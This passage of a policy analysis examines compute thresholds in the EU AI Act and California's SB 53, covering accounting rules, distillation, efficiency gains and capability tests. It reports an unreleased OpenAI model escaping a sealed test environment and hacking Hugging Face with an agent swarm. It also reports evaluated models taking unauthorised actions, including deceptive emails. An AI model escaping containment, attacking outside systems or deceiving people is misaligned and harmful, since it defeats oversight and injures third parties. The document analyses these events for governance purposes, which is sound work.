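An outsider who knew only the chip-hours would have to guess the utilisation. The Commission assumes 50 per cent in its worked examples, which here would give 4.7 × 10^24 operations, over 40 per cent too high. DeepSeek also did much of its arithmetic with 8-bit numbers, for which the chips' peak speed is twice as high. An analyst who combined that speed with the usual guess at utilisation would get roughly twice that estimate. For the legal count, the guidelines treat all operations equally, whatever their precision.

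Even with perfect records, the two methods can give different totals. To save memory, developers often delete intermediate results during the forward pass and recalculate them during the backward pass. If they recalculate everything, the chips perform eight operations per parameter per token, a third more than the formula gives. The Commission lets developers leave out this repeated work. Chip-hours also include work lost when a run crashes and restarts from an earlier saved copy.

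### What belongs in the total

According to Heim and Koessler, there was no standard method for measuring training compute in 2024, but the exact details were not critical because the compute used for the largest runs was growing about fourfold each year. At that rate, a 30 per cent error amounts to a little over two months of growth. Such an error matters less to someone studying trends than to a developer near a legal threshold, for whom a choice about what to include can decide whether the duties apply.

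The EU guidelines define compute in two ways. For the 10^25 threshold, developers report cumulative compute, which generally covers everything that contributes to the model's capabilities. For models below that level, training compute means only the operations that directly contribute to updating the parameters. California's SB 53, as reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), counts the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification.

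| Computation | EU guidelines, for the 10^25 threshold | California SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Main training run | Counts | Counts |
| The developer's own fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | Counts | Counts |
| Earlier training of a model whose parameters the developer reuses | Counts | Appears to count |
| Generating synthetic data that stays private | Counts, including discarded samples | Not mentioned |
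| Generating synthetic data that is publicly available | Does not count | Not mentioned |
| Exploratory research and failed data experiments | Does not count | Not mentioned |
| Training a larger model that serves as a teacher | Does not count | Not mentioned |
| Training models that score outputs during reinforcement learning | Does not count | Not mentioned |
| Safety tests and other evaluations | Does not count | Not mentioned |

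In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, a program or another model scores the attempts, and the computer adjusts the parameters to make successful behaviour more likely. Producing an attempt requires only the forward pass, which takes about two operations per parameter per token, while learning from it takes about six. Suppose a model with 100 billion parameters writes 5 trillion tokens of attempts and learns from 2 trillion of them. Writing the attempts takes 1.0 × 10^24 operations and learning from them takes 1.2 × 10^24, so a count limited to parameter updates would miss almost half the total. The Commission's accounting rules do not mention these attempts, but its general rule and its decision to count discarded samples of synthetic data suggest that all of them belong in the cumulative total.

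Heim and Koessler would count only the main training run, known as pre-training, and leave out reinforcement learning and fine-tuning. They note that the research linking compute to performance used pre-training compute, that fine-tuning usually added only about 1 per cent (14 per cent in the largest case they knew, apart from one small robotics model), and that developers fine-tune the same model many times, which makes repeated measurement impractical. The argument that the added compute is small is much weaker now, because developers have since put far more computation into reinforcement learning. Even in 2024 it was open to objection because, as Heim and Koessler acknowledge, improvements after pre-training can be worth as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute. California and the EU are probably right to count reinforcement learning and fine-tuning, although even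 a complete count will understate improvements that took little compute.

**Synthetic data** is training material that a model generates. If a developer produces 100 samples and keeps the best ten, the EU count includes the computation for all 100, because the developer needed all of them to find the best ten. The count excludes publicly available synthetic data, which may be impossible to distinguish from other public text. So the same text can add to one developer's total but not another's, depending on whether the company that generated it published it.

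**Models trained on another model's outputs.** Developers often train a small model to imitate a larger one, a technique called distillation. For example, suppose a teacher with 400 billion parameters took 4 × 10^25 operations to train. It generates a trillion tokens of private training text, which takes 8 × 10^23 operations. A student with 10 billion parameters then trains on this text and 9 trillion other tokens, which takes 6 × 10^23. Under the EU rules, the student's total is the sum of these last two figures, 1.4 × 10^24, or about a seventh of the threshold. The teacher's own training does not count. If it did, developers would have to trace the origins of every text their models trained on, which most could not do. But excluding it makes the student's total a poor measure of how much computation its abilities ultimately depend on.

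**Discarded runs.** The guidelines exclude experiments that improve the final model only through what people learned from them. A failed full-size run would presumably be excluded too if the developer started again from scratch. If the new run started from the failed run's saved parameters, the compute used to train them would count, because the guidelines include the training of any reused parameters.

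SB 53 has no comparable list, so a developer in California whose training compute is near 10^26 operations has to decide most of these questions without guidance from the statute. The shorter definition is easier to read, but two honest developers with identical training records could reach different conclusions about whether they had crossed the threshold.

### When another company modifies the model

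Under a separate Commission rule, a company that modifies someone else's general-purpose model normally takes on a provider's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. The Commission made the threshold relative because training on the same additional data takes more compute on a larger model, so a fixed number would treat companies that modify large and small models differently. It expects few modifications to reach a third at present.

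A third of Llama 3.1 405B's training compute is about 1.3 × 10^25 operations. A company could therefore use 1.2 × 10^25 to modify Llama and stay below the modification threshold, even though training a new model with the same amount would exceed the EU's main threshold. If the company cannot know or estimate the original compute, the guidelines set the modification threshold at a third of 10^25, or about 3.3 × 10^24, for a model already classed as posing systemic risk. Anyone modifying a large model whose developer keeps its compute secret may thus face a lower threshold than someone modifying Llama. The one-third figure is only an indicator of whether the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk.

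California's vetoed SB 1047 would have used fixed amounts. Pistillo and colleagues report that it covered a model fine-tuned from another covered model if the fine-tuning used at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million. SB 53 has no such provision. It defines a frontier developer by the computing power that "the person has used, or intends to use", which seems to exempt a startup that lightly fine-tunes another company's frontier model. But its definition of a frontier model also counts the computing power used in the original training run, so a court would have to decide how to reconcile the two definitions.

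### The EU's lower threshold

The guidelines also use compute to decide which models are general-purpose. The indicator is training compute above 10^23 operations, together with the ability to generate text, speech, or images or video from text. The Commission chose this number by estimating the compute used to train widely used models with around a billion parameters. One has 3.8 billion parameters and took 7.5 × 10^22 operations to train. Another has 600 million parameters but took 1.3 × 10^23 operations, because its developer trained it on eleven times as many tokens. Parameter count alone would rank the first model higher, even though the second took more compute to train.

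The consultation draft had proposed 10^22 operations, according to the law firm Bird & Bird's *Taking the EU AI Act to Practice*. The Commission raised the figure after deciding that several of its smaller example models, which universities and non-profits had trained purely for research, were not typical of what the act should cover. It can also set the indicator aside in unusual cases. A model that only transcribes speech is not general-purpose even if it was trained with 10^24 operations, while a model below 10^23 is covered if it can competently do a wide range of tasks.

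These numbers appear unchanged. Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026), a July law firm update, still gives 10^23 as the indicator. It dates the guidelines to 2026, whereas the Commission's text is dated 18 July 2025. This is weak evidence of a new version, because the update gives two different dates for the guidelines and describes no change to the threshold. The EU's amending law of July 2026 also left the rules for general-purpose models in place, according to Mondaq's *EU Digital Omnibus On AI Enters Into Force*. The guidelines show how the Commission intends to enforce the act, but they do not bind developers, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the act authoritatively.

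### Who can check the number

Anyone can download the files of an openly released model such as Llama or DeepSeek-V3 and count the parameters, but they have to take the developer's word for the number of training tokens. Most developers of leading closed models publish neither number, so outsiders have to piece together an estimate from news reports, chip purchases and the model's performance.

Small uncertainties multiply in such an estimate. Suppose reporters learn that a company used between 20,000 and 30,000 H100 chips for 80 to 110 days, and an analyst puts utilisation at between 30 and 45 per cent. The total could be from 4.1 × 10^25 to 1.3 × 10^26 operations. The model is clearly above the EU threshold, but nobody outside the company could say whether it is above California's. When the Commission published its guidelines, Epoch AI had identified at least 201 models above 10^23 operations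 and another 126 that might be, according to The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not*. More than a third of the candidates were uncertain. Regulators can use estimates like these to decide which companies to question, but not to prove that a company near a threshold broke the law.

Cloud companies that rent out chips have better information. Heim and Koessler argue that these companies could verify a customer's compute without revealing its technical secrets, because bills and usage records show how many chips ran and for how long. Multiplying chip-hours by peak speed gives a ceiling on the number of operations. Peak speed depends on the number format the developer used, so a verifier would need to know that too. For DeepSeek-V3's main run, the ceiling is 9.5 × 10^24 at 16-bit speed, which is just under the EU threshold and would make an estimate of utilisation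 unnecessary. At 8-bit speed it is 1.9 × 10^25, which is over the threshold. Chip-hours alone also do not show whether the chips were training one model, training several, or answering users' questions. A company such as Google, which trains models in its own data centres, has no outside cloud provider that could verify its compute.

Regulators can ask developers directly how much compute they used. A developer that reaches the EU threshold has to report its compute to the Commission to two significant figures and describe how it made the estimate. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has also been able to demand documents and information from developers of general-purpose models (高 2026, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, Yicai). It can also evaluate models, restrict their access to the market and impose fines of up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI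 models, block market access*). By November it was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents (Uuk 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). Questioning developers would work for compute too, since training logs and hardware records are much harder to misread than a company's account of how dangerous its model is.

California's arrangements are weaker. SB 53 requires a frontier developer to publish a model's release date, languages, intended uses and several other facts, but not its training compute. A developer that concludes it is below 10^26 operations need not publish that conclusion or the calculation behind it. The law also requires the state's Department of Technology to review its definitions every year, starting by January 2027, and to aim for definitions that people other than the developer can verify.

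Regulators can verify training compute where they can inspect a developer's records, as in the EU. Compute would be a poor basis for a rule that relied on competitors, journalists or researchers to notice violations.

### When the number is available and what it costs

Developers can forecast compute because they have to reserve chips before a large run. The Commission expects them to estimate compute before the main run begins and to notify it within two weeks of learning that the model will cross the threshold, even if training has not started. SB 53 likewise covers a developer that has begun training and intends to use enough computing power to cross its threshold.

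An early estimate may still turn out wrong. The Commission accepts a 30 per cent margin of error, so if the estimate is between about 7.7 × 10^24 and 1.4 × 10^25 operations, the true figure could be on either side of the EU threshold. The total can also grow after release, because the Commission treats everything a developer later does to a model as part of the same model's life. Developers below the threshold therefore have to keep counting. For example, if the main run took 8 × 10^24 operations and a year of further reinforcement learning added 2.5 × 10^24, the model would cross the threshold while the public was already using it.

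Most developers can count their training compute with little effort. A startup running 64 H100 chips at peak speed for a year would perform only 2.0 × 10^24 operations, so the receipt for the chips is enough to show that any model it trains from scratch in that time will stay below 10^25. The same startup could pass the lower threshold of 10^23 in about 46 days at 40 per cent utilisation, and would need a proper estimate to know whether the documentation and copyright duties might apply. Detailed accounts of synthetic data, reused parameters and reinforcement learning are a burden only for developers near a threshold. Those near 10^25 or 10^26 are spending millions of dollars on chips and already have good reason to track how they are used.

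## Check where training compute parts from capability and harm

Even a precise figure for training compute gives little information about what a model can do. Two models trained with the same amount of compute may differ greatly in capability, and one model may be far more dangerous than another that is equally capable. Anyone who writes a compute threshold into law needs to know how closely compute tracks danger and how quickly that relationship is weakening.

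### The case for compute

The best evidence for compute comes from scaling laws, which describe how models improve as developers train them with more computation. Kaplan and colleagues, in their 2020 paper on the subject, measured a language model's loss, a number for how badly it predicts the next token in text it has not seen. When the model and its training data grew together, loss fell roughly as

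L ∝ C^(−0.05),

where C is training compute. Ten times as much compute multiplies the loss by about 0.89, a fall of 11 per cent. That may sound minor, but small falls in loss have come with large gains in ability. In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, a post from November 2026, the company's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki puts GPT-3.5 at about 0.99 on a closely related measure and GPT-4 at about 0.91. The first model could hold a conversation, and the second could work through problems step by step.

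Heim and Koessler defend compute thresholds on the grounds that more compute tends to lower loss, and lower loss tends to bring greater capability and so greater risk. More capable models can do more damage when misused. People also rely on them more heavily, so their failures can do more harm.

Compute also has practical advantages. Developers know how much they will use before training begins, so a law can require them to protect a model from theft during training. A compute threshold also spares most small developers from the obligations without a special exemption, because large runs are expensive. Heim and Koessler estimate that a run of 10^25 operations costs about $7 million and one of 10^26 about $70 million, counting only the final run and assuming cheap chip rental.

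Heim and Koessler want compute to serve only as a first filter. The US Environmental Protection Agency assesses ecological risks this way, studying a site in detail only if the concentration of a contaminant passes a set level. Pistillo and colleagues also defend compute as a trigger for further evaluation, but not as the sole basis for regulation. Heim and Koessler would leave problems such as copyright infringement or biased hiring software to rules that don't use a compute threshold.

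Training compute is a weak proxy for capability and harm. On some tasks, larger models have done worse than smaller ones, at least for a while. Some abilities seem to appear suddenly while loss improves gradually. The correlation also weakens with each step from compute to loss, from loss to capability, and from capability to risk. If compute affected risk only through these steps, and the correlation at each were 0.8 (an invented figure), the correlation between compute and risk would be about 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or 0.51.

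### Hooker's objection

Sara Hooker, then head of the AI company Cohere's research lab, made the best-known case against compute thresholds in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024). She argues that the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changing quickly, so a law with a fixed threshold will soon fail to cover the risks it was written to address.

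Part of her evidence is that small models often beat much larger ones. Llama 3 8B, which Meta released in 2024, outperforms Falcon 180B, a 2023 model from Abu Dhabi, with less than a twentieth of the parameters. The parameter counts exaggerate the difference in compute, because Meta trained its small model on far more text. By the usual formula, training took about 7.2 × 10^23 operations for Llama 3 8B and 3.8 × 10^24 for Falcon 180B. The better model still used only about a fifth of the compute, which is a serious problem for using compute as a proxy for capability.

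Hooker also points out that scaling laws predict loss much better than they predict particular abilities. This matters because the drafters of a 10^26 threshold were mostly worried about abilities that no model had yet shown. Pachocki, who is far more favourable to measuring progress in training, concedes that it was not at all clear beforehand which abilities would appear at which loss.

Heim and Koessler reply that Hooker overlooks the purpose of compute thresholds. People can use compute to decide which models to test without believing that it measures risk. The reply is fair, but it doesn't settle how long the thresholds will remain useful. Heim and Koessler expected the connection between compute and risk to weaken gradually, while Hooker thought thresholds might quickly become obsolete. Which view was closer to the truth depends on how much each cause of divergence has grown since 2024.

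### Better algorithms

Developers keep finding ways to get the same performance from less training compute, such as better network designs, training procedures and data selection. DeepSeek-V3 took less than a tenth of the compute of Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta had released five months earlier, but DeepSeek's technical report gives V3 higher scores on most of the benchmarks it uses to compare them. So a near-frontier model was already well below the EU's threshold in 2024.

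A single pair of models makes a poor estimate of the trend. Meta had deliberately chosen a simple design, and DeepSeek trained V3 partly on the outputs of another of its models. More systematic estimates look at how much compute developers needed to reach a fixed level of performance in different years:

- Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, found that the compute needed for a particular standard of image recognition halved every 16 months between 2012 and 2019. That is a gain of about 1.7 times a year.
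- Ho, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, estimated a halving time of about eight months for language models between 2012 and 2023, or 2.8 times a year. Their 95 per cent interval runs from five to 14 months, which means anything from 1.8 to 5.3 times a year.
- Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, guessed about four times a year in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (2025). He had access to internal data but did not publish the calculation.

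The pace may since have increased. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, examined Anthropic's internal data in 2026 and found that the company was developing its systems about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* reports that the estimate ranged from about 1.3 to three times, and that METR thought most of the acceleration probably came from AI doing AI research. METR measured growth in capability, which also reflects extra spending, so its finding doesn't justify simply doubling the older efficiency estimates. But it is a reason to consider rates above the historical range.

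If efficiency improves by a factor of g each year, a capability that costs 10^26 operations today will cost

10^26 / g^t

after t years. The table works this out for three rates. Threefold is close to the central estimate of Ho and colleagues, and sixfold is a little above the top of their interval. Sixteenfold is a severe test of what happens if AI research speeds up dramatically. The last column starts from Heim and Koessler's $70 million and also assumes, as they do, that the price of computation halves every 2.1 years.

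| Yearly gain | Operations needed after two years | Time until 10^25 is enough | Cost of the run after two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threefold | 1.1 × 10^25 | 25 months | $4.0 million |
| Sixfold | 2.8 × 10^24 | 15 months | $1.0 million |
| Sixteenfold | 3.9 × 10^23 | 10 months | $140,000 |

Even at the slowest of these rates, the compute needed for the capability falls almost to the EU's threshold in two years. At the fastest, a university department could afford the training run. Compute was attractive as a trigger partly because it exempted small developers at little risk, but that depends on small developers being unable to build anything dangerous. If a capability is dangerous when a large company first develops it, it will usually still be dangerous when a startup can reproduce it for a million dollars, unless defences have improved.

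Ho and colleagues measured only how well models predict text, and the compute needed for a dangerous skill could fall faster or slower than the compute needed for text prediction. They also found that growth in compute had contributed more to progress than better algorithms had. Compute therefore remained very informative during the period they studied, although the capability that a given amount of compute produced was changing.

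### Computation after pre-training and during use

Scaling laws describe pre-training, when a model learns to predict text. Since 2024, developers have made large gains from the reinforcement learning that follows. The best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale, began to rise about 90 per cent faster in April 2024. Epoch AI's *ai capabilities progress has sped up* notes that this roughly coincided with the rise of reasoning models, which developers train with reinforcement learning to work through a problem at length before answering.

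*Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) presents evidence that pre-training can be a poor guide to the finished model. Jared Kaplan, who led the 2020 work on scaling laws and is now Anthropic's chief science officer, was responding to Pachocki's proposal that companies adopt common limits based partly on pre-training loss. The figures below cover four OpenAI models and come from a Chinese news report on Kaplan's post, IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*. The capability score is Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index.

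| Model | Pre-training loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit on pre-training loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 before o3, even though o3 is more capable. Three versions of Claude Sonnet had almost identical losses, while their scores rose from 130 to 140.

Such similar losses suggest that GPT-4o, o1 and o3 had very similar pre-training, although loss is not a measure of compute and these figures do not prove that the models took equal amounts. If their pre-training was that similar, a regulator who followed Heim and Koessler's advice to count only pre-training would have recorded almost the same total for models 22 points apart. Including reinforcement learning, as the EU and California do, would capture some of the difference. The total still would not show how much ability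 each operation added, and an operation in reinforcement learning may add much more or much less than one in pre-training.

Pachocki has a reasonable answer to part of this. He thinks that most later training draws out abilities that pre-training has already created, and OpenAI's loss figures do track the large steps between generations. The loss has now fallen below 0.8, which he connects with new abilities in mathematics and cybersecurity. But the OpenAI data fit both views. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thezvi observes that pre-training changed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, nearly three years later, and then began to improve quickly again with GPT-5.3. Pre-training may therefore be a good measure of progress over a decade but give very little help in deciding which of this year's models a law should cover.

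A model's abilities can also grow during use, with no further training. In *Learning to Reason with LLMs* (2024), OpenAI tested its o1 model on AIME, a difficult mathematics competition for American school students. The model solved 74 per cent of the problems with one attempt at each, 83 per cent when OpenAI took the most common answer from 64 attempts, and 93 per cent when a program chose among 1,000 attempts.

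The training total is the same in all three cases, and the extra computation is tiny by comparison. If a model with 100 billion active parameters writes 1,000 attempts of 10,000 tokens each, it uses about 2 × 10^18 operations, one five-millionth of 10^25. A customer could pay for this without the developer or the regulator knowing. Adding computation during use to the legal count would not help much, because the total would mostly reflect how popular the model was, and one determined user would barely change it.

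### Learning from a stronger model

The first company to reach a capability usually has to pay for many experiments. Later companies can skip much of that work through distillation, which means training on the outputs of the first company's model.

DeepSeek demonstrated the effect in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). Its researchers collected about 800,000 answers, most of them written by R1, a large reasoning model, and used them to train several small open models. One of these had only 7 billion parameters. It solved 55.5 per cent of the 2024 AIME problems, while GPT-4o, a much larger general model, solved 9.3 per cent. If the answers averaged 5,000 tokens and the model went through them twice, this training took

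6 × (7 × 10^9) × (8 × 10^9) ≈ 3.4 × 10^20 operations.

Alibaba had already used roughly 8 × 10^23 operations to train the underlying small model, so training the new ability added less than 0.1 per cent to the total. DeepSeek also tried large-scale reinforcement learning directly on a 32-billion-parameter model, which scored 47 per cent, compared with 72.6 per cent for a model of the same size that had learned from R1's answers.

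These results are in competition mathematics, where it is easy to check answers and collect good examples. The small model did not become as capable as R1 or GPT-4o in general. But that offers little reassurance to a regulator worried about one dangerous skill, since somebody might transfer that skill alone.

It is harder to establish how much the leading companies rely on this technique. Understanding AI's *It's the end of pretraining as we know it* reports a claim by the research firm SemiAnalysis that Anthropic used Claude 3.5 Opus, a large model it never released, to generate training data for the smaller Claude 3.5 Sonnet. In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, Amodei denied that training 3.5 Sonnet involved a larger model in any way. Outsiders cannot tell who is right, even if they know how much compute was used to train Sonnet.

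A compute threshold therefore works better as a legal trigger for leading developers than for followers. It may alert a regulator when a capability first appears in a very large model, but it probably won't when a tenth company acquires the same capability from public outputs.

### Specialised models

General-purpose models need a lot of compute partly because they learn about many subjects. A much smaller model for one scientific field can still be useful or dangerous.

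*Dual use of artificial-intelligence-powered drug discovery* (Urbina, Lentzos, Invernizzi and colleagues, 2022) describes an AI model whose training compute would never have marked it as a concern. A company used the model to design medicines, with software that normally penalised molecules it predicted to be toxic. For a conference on chemical weapons, researchers had the software reward toxicity instead. In less than six hours on the company's own server, the model proposed 40,000 molecules that met their criteria, including the nerve agent VX. The researchers made none of the molecules, and making a nerve agent is much harder than designing one.

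Evo 2, a model of genetic sequences that the Arc Institute released in 2025, has 40 billion parameters and was trained on about 9.3 trillion letters of DNA, using roughly 2.2 × 10^24 operations. That is below the EU's main threshold but about 22 times the threshold for biological models in President Biden's executive order. To make misuse harder, Evo 2's developers left the genomes of viruses that infect humans, other animals and plants out of the training data. Including them would have made the model more dangerous but hardly changed the compute, because viral genomes are short.

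Researchers in Toronto have also looked at harmful uses of small models that people can run on their own computers. Heim and Koessler argue that other laws, such as sector-specific rules or ordinary criminal law, should deal with such cases. This seems right for most specialised models, as long as those other laws exist. A legislature that passes only a general compute threshold leaves chemical design software unaddressed.

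### What companies disclosed in 2025 and 2026

In *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), Epoch AI concluded that OpenAI had probably trained GPT-5 with less compute than GPT-4.5, even though GPT-5 was more capable and came out about half a year later. Until then, defenders of compute thresholds could argue that the most capable general-purpose models were the ones trained with the most compute. Epoch thought OpenAI could gain more at the time from extra reinforcement learning on a smaller model than from another enormous pre-training run. OpenAI had not published compute totals for either model, so this was an estimate, and Epoch expected the next generation to use more compute again.

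On 4 December 2026, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish, who had worked with Kaplan on the 2020 scaling paper, said that most of the Claude models the company had released that year took less than 10^26 operations to train, and some took considerably less. According to IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs*, he said the models below 10^26 included some that had advanced the frontier of capability. He credited better algorithms with much of the recent progress and warned that a 10^26 threshold alone could miss capable models.

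McCandlish gave no totals for individual models and no accounting method, and nobody outside Anthropic has verified the claim. backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, reports that he later said the figure includes training after pre-training. It is still unclear how he treated synthetic data, which can add substantially to the total under the EU's rules. "Most" is also a weak claim, since Anthropic releases several small models each year. In a reply to the same post, Vladimir Nesov argues that Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, could be above 10^26 even if the statement is true.

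Anthropic has interests on both sides. It has campaigned since June for a threshold of 10^25, and the disclosure supports its argument. A reputation for efficiency is also valuable as it prepares to sell shares to the public. But McCandlish says the lower threshold may cover more of Anthropic's models than of its competitors', and that publishing the information puts the company at a competitive disadvantage. His claim also fits Epoch's May 2026 estimate that only three models were above 10^26.

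If he is right, California's law can cover a developer because of one very large model, while several of its other leading models fall outside the duties that apply to each frontier model. A regulator who reads "frontier developer" in the statute might reasonably assume that those duties apply to all of the developer's leading models.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 an unreleased OpenAI model attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. According to thezvi's *AI #179 Part 1*, OpenAI had lowered the model's safeguards for a cybersecurity test and left it unsupervised. The model escaped the sealed test environment and used a swarm of agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, to break into Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI took about a week to find out what had happened, and later shut the model down permanently.

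California's SB 53 did not cover the attack, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). McCandlish attributes this to the law's reliance on a threshold of 10^26 operations. An analysis for the California State Assembly lists the exclusion of models below the compute threshold among the changes made to satisfy the bill's opponents. But McCandlish also says that Anthropic cannot see other companies' training data. Only OpenAI, or a regulator with its records, could confirm that the model was below the threshold.

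The wording of SB 53 suggests a different explanation. The law counts a loss of control over a frontier model as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. A model's break-in to a company's computers would not meet that condition, even if the model had taken 10^27 operations to train. Another clause covers models that deceive their developer to get around its controls, but it requires evidence of increased catastrophic risk and exempts tests designed to bring out such behaviour. If these definitions were the obstacle, a threshold of 10^25 operations would have made no difference. Critics of compute thresholds should be careful with this example until someone establishes which part of the law failed.

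In August, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, which the company had opposed, according to Constantin's *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (2026). In November the state published *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, a report recommending new legislation. The Governor of California's press release on the report, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), lists baseline standards for all AI companies, independent testing throughout development and a power to order an emergency shutdown. Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* (2026) adds that companies would have to report critical incidents within 48 hours, down from 15 days.

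Neither list includes a new cut-off for training compute, and neither settles whether the old one kept the July attack out of scope. A standard that literally applied to every AI company would not need a compute threshold. The state does propose another use for compute measurements, which is to make developers disclose how much compute they devote to automating AI research. Wiblin explains in *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI* that the state would also gain the power to cap that amount. This would directly measure an activity that worries the state, whatever the size of the resulting model. The recommendations still need approval from the legislature, which was due to return on 7 December.

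### What remains of the argument for a filter

Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, an article from autumn 2024, defends compute thresholds against examples like these. It argues that a first filter can be crude because the law imposes restrictions only after testing. Critics who would rather measure danger directly still have to decide which models to test. If every new model must be tested, startups will pay for thousands of evaluations that find no danger.

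Epoch had identified at least 201 models above 10^23 operations by mid-2025, and around 18 above 10^25 in May 2026. Assuming each evaluation costs $200,000, testing the first group would cost about $40 million and testing the second about $3.6 million.

This argument is still sound when the filter includes a harmless model, since the extra evaluation wastes some money and the developer can then show that the model is harmless. But it doesn't justify leaving out dangerous models, because nobody tests them and the mistake may go unnoticed until there is an incident.

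*Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* responded to this by noting that the most advanced language models had consistently been those trained with the most compute. In 2024 that was a good reason to keep compute thresholds. Epoch's estimate for GPT-5 and McCandlish's statement about Claude now count against it. Both have gaps, but they come from sources with very different interests. The article also foresaw that o1 could cause problems for training compute thresholds. It suggested counting the compute used for reinforcement learning or while a model is in use, or covering models of similar capability regardless of compute.

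The evidence counts more against the 10^26 threshold than against using compute at all. Nothing McCandlish said implies that a small startup can build a frontier model from scratch, and compute still rules out many models that nobody needs to worry about. But it has become much worse at distinguishing among large developers' models, which is what a threshold of 10^26 is meant to do. A threshold of 10^25 would work better for now, though DeepSeek-V3 was already below it in 2024 and better algorithms will bring more models under it. Hooker seems to have been more accurate than Heim and Koessler about the speed of the change, but Heim and Koessler's advice to use compute only to decide whom to examine has held up well.

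A regulator with access to developers' records can check whether its threshold still covers the most capable models. It could take the ten most capable general-purpose models by some independent measure, request the training compute of each under the same accounting rules, and count how many exceed the threshold. If nine do, the threshold is still working as intended, but if only four do, most of the leading models go unexamined, even if all the compute was counted accurately. With efficiency improving sixfold a year, a reassuring result would be out of date in little more than a year.

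## Test whether benchmark scores and capability evaluations can carry a legal duty

The result of a capability test depends heavily on who runs it and how, and in 2026 these differences were large enough to reverse a legal outcome. This is a problem for writing a capability measure into law in place of a compute threshold. The idea has some support, since Koessler and colleagues consider capability a better proxy for risk than compute. It might also seem simpler, because a regulator that checks its compute threshold against the ten most capable models already needs an independent measure of capability.

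### A general score or a test for one danger

Some measures rank models by overall ability. Epoch AI's Capabilities Index does this by giving every model an ability C, and every benchmark a difficulty D and a steepness α. Epoch chooses these numbers so that the formula

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

comes as close as possible to the scores that models actually achieved. A model whose ability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50 per cent. Because easy and hard benchmarks overlap, Epoch can compare models that never took the same test, and the index can keep rising after one benchmark reaches its maximum.

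A law based on the index might require developers to notify the regulator of any model that scores above 150, the level of OpenAI's GPT-5. That rule is short, but it would let Epoch, a private organisation that updates the index for research, decide which models the law covers. When Epoch adds data, older scores can move slightly. Its tables put OpenAI's o1 at 142.3 in one edition and 142.7 in a later one, so a law with a cut-off of 142.5 would have started to cover o1 although neither had changed. Lawmakers could name a fixed edition, but it would not include new benchmarks, so the index would lose its main advantage.

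A law could instead target one specific danger. For example, it might require the strictest protection against theft for any model that can break into three out of ten fully updated computer systems, using ordinary software tools and no human help. This test is much more closely tied to the harm than a general score is, so it could support a heavier duty. It would also take far more drafting, because someone would have to settle how many attempts the model gets, how much computing power it may use, who provides the tools, and whether the developer's safeguards are switched on.

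METR's *Pre-Frontier Safety Framework*, a template for companies well behind the leading ones, combines a general threshold with specific benchmarks. A company may treat its model as safe from catastrophic risk only if the model is below the general threshold, such as the frontier of early 2024, and does substantially worse than those frontier models and human experts on some cheap benchmarks. In a law, meeting both conditions would exempt a model from more expensive tests. The general threshold guards against dangers that nobody thought to test for, and the benchmarks can detect a specialised model that is poor at everything else.

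Exemptions of this kind rely on low scores. Low scores are weaker evidence than high ones because a model may fail due to poor tools or too little time, or because it behaves differently under test.

Some capability tests are also dangerous to run. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the UK's AI Security Institute gave two models internet access and turned off key safeguards for cybersecurity evaluations in July. The institute recorded 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations, including deceptive emails. A law that requires such tests therefore needs rules for containing them, and a startup may not be able to comply safely on its own.

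### One model, several honest scores

ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of unfamiliar puzzle games in which a model has to work out the rules and goals itself. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs it, tested OpenAI's flagship model GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. To play, a model needs a harness, which is software that shows it the game, carries out its moves and determines what it can remember.

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives results for two harnesses. The Standard harness is the same for every company's models and carries forward only the notes the model keeps. The Provider Adapter uses OpenAI-designed features that preserve the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condense long histories. ARC Prize also varied how much reasoning Astra did.

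| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

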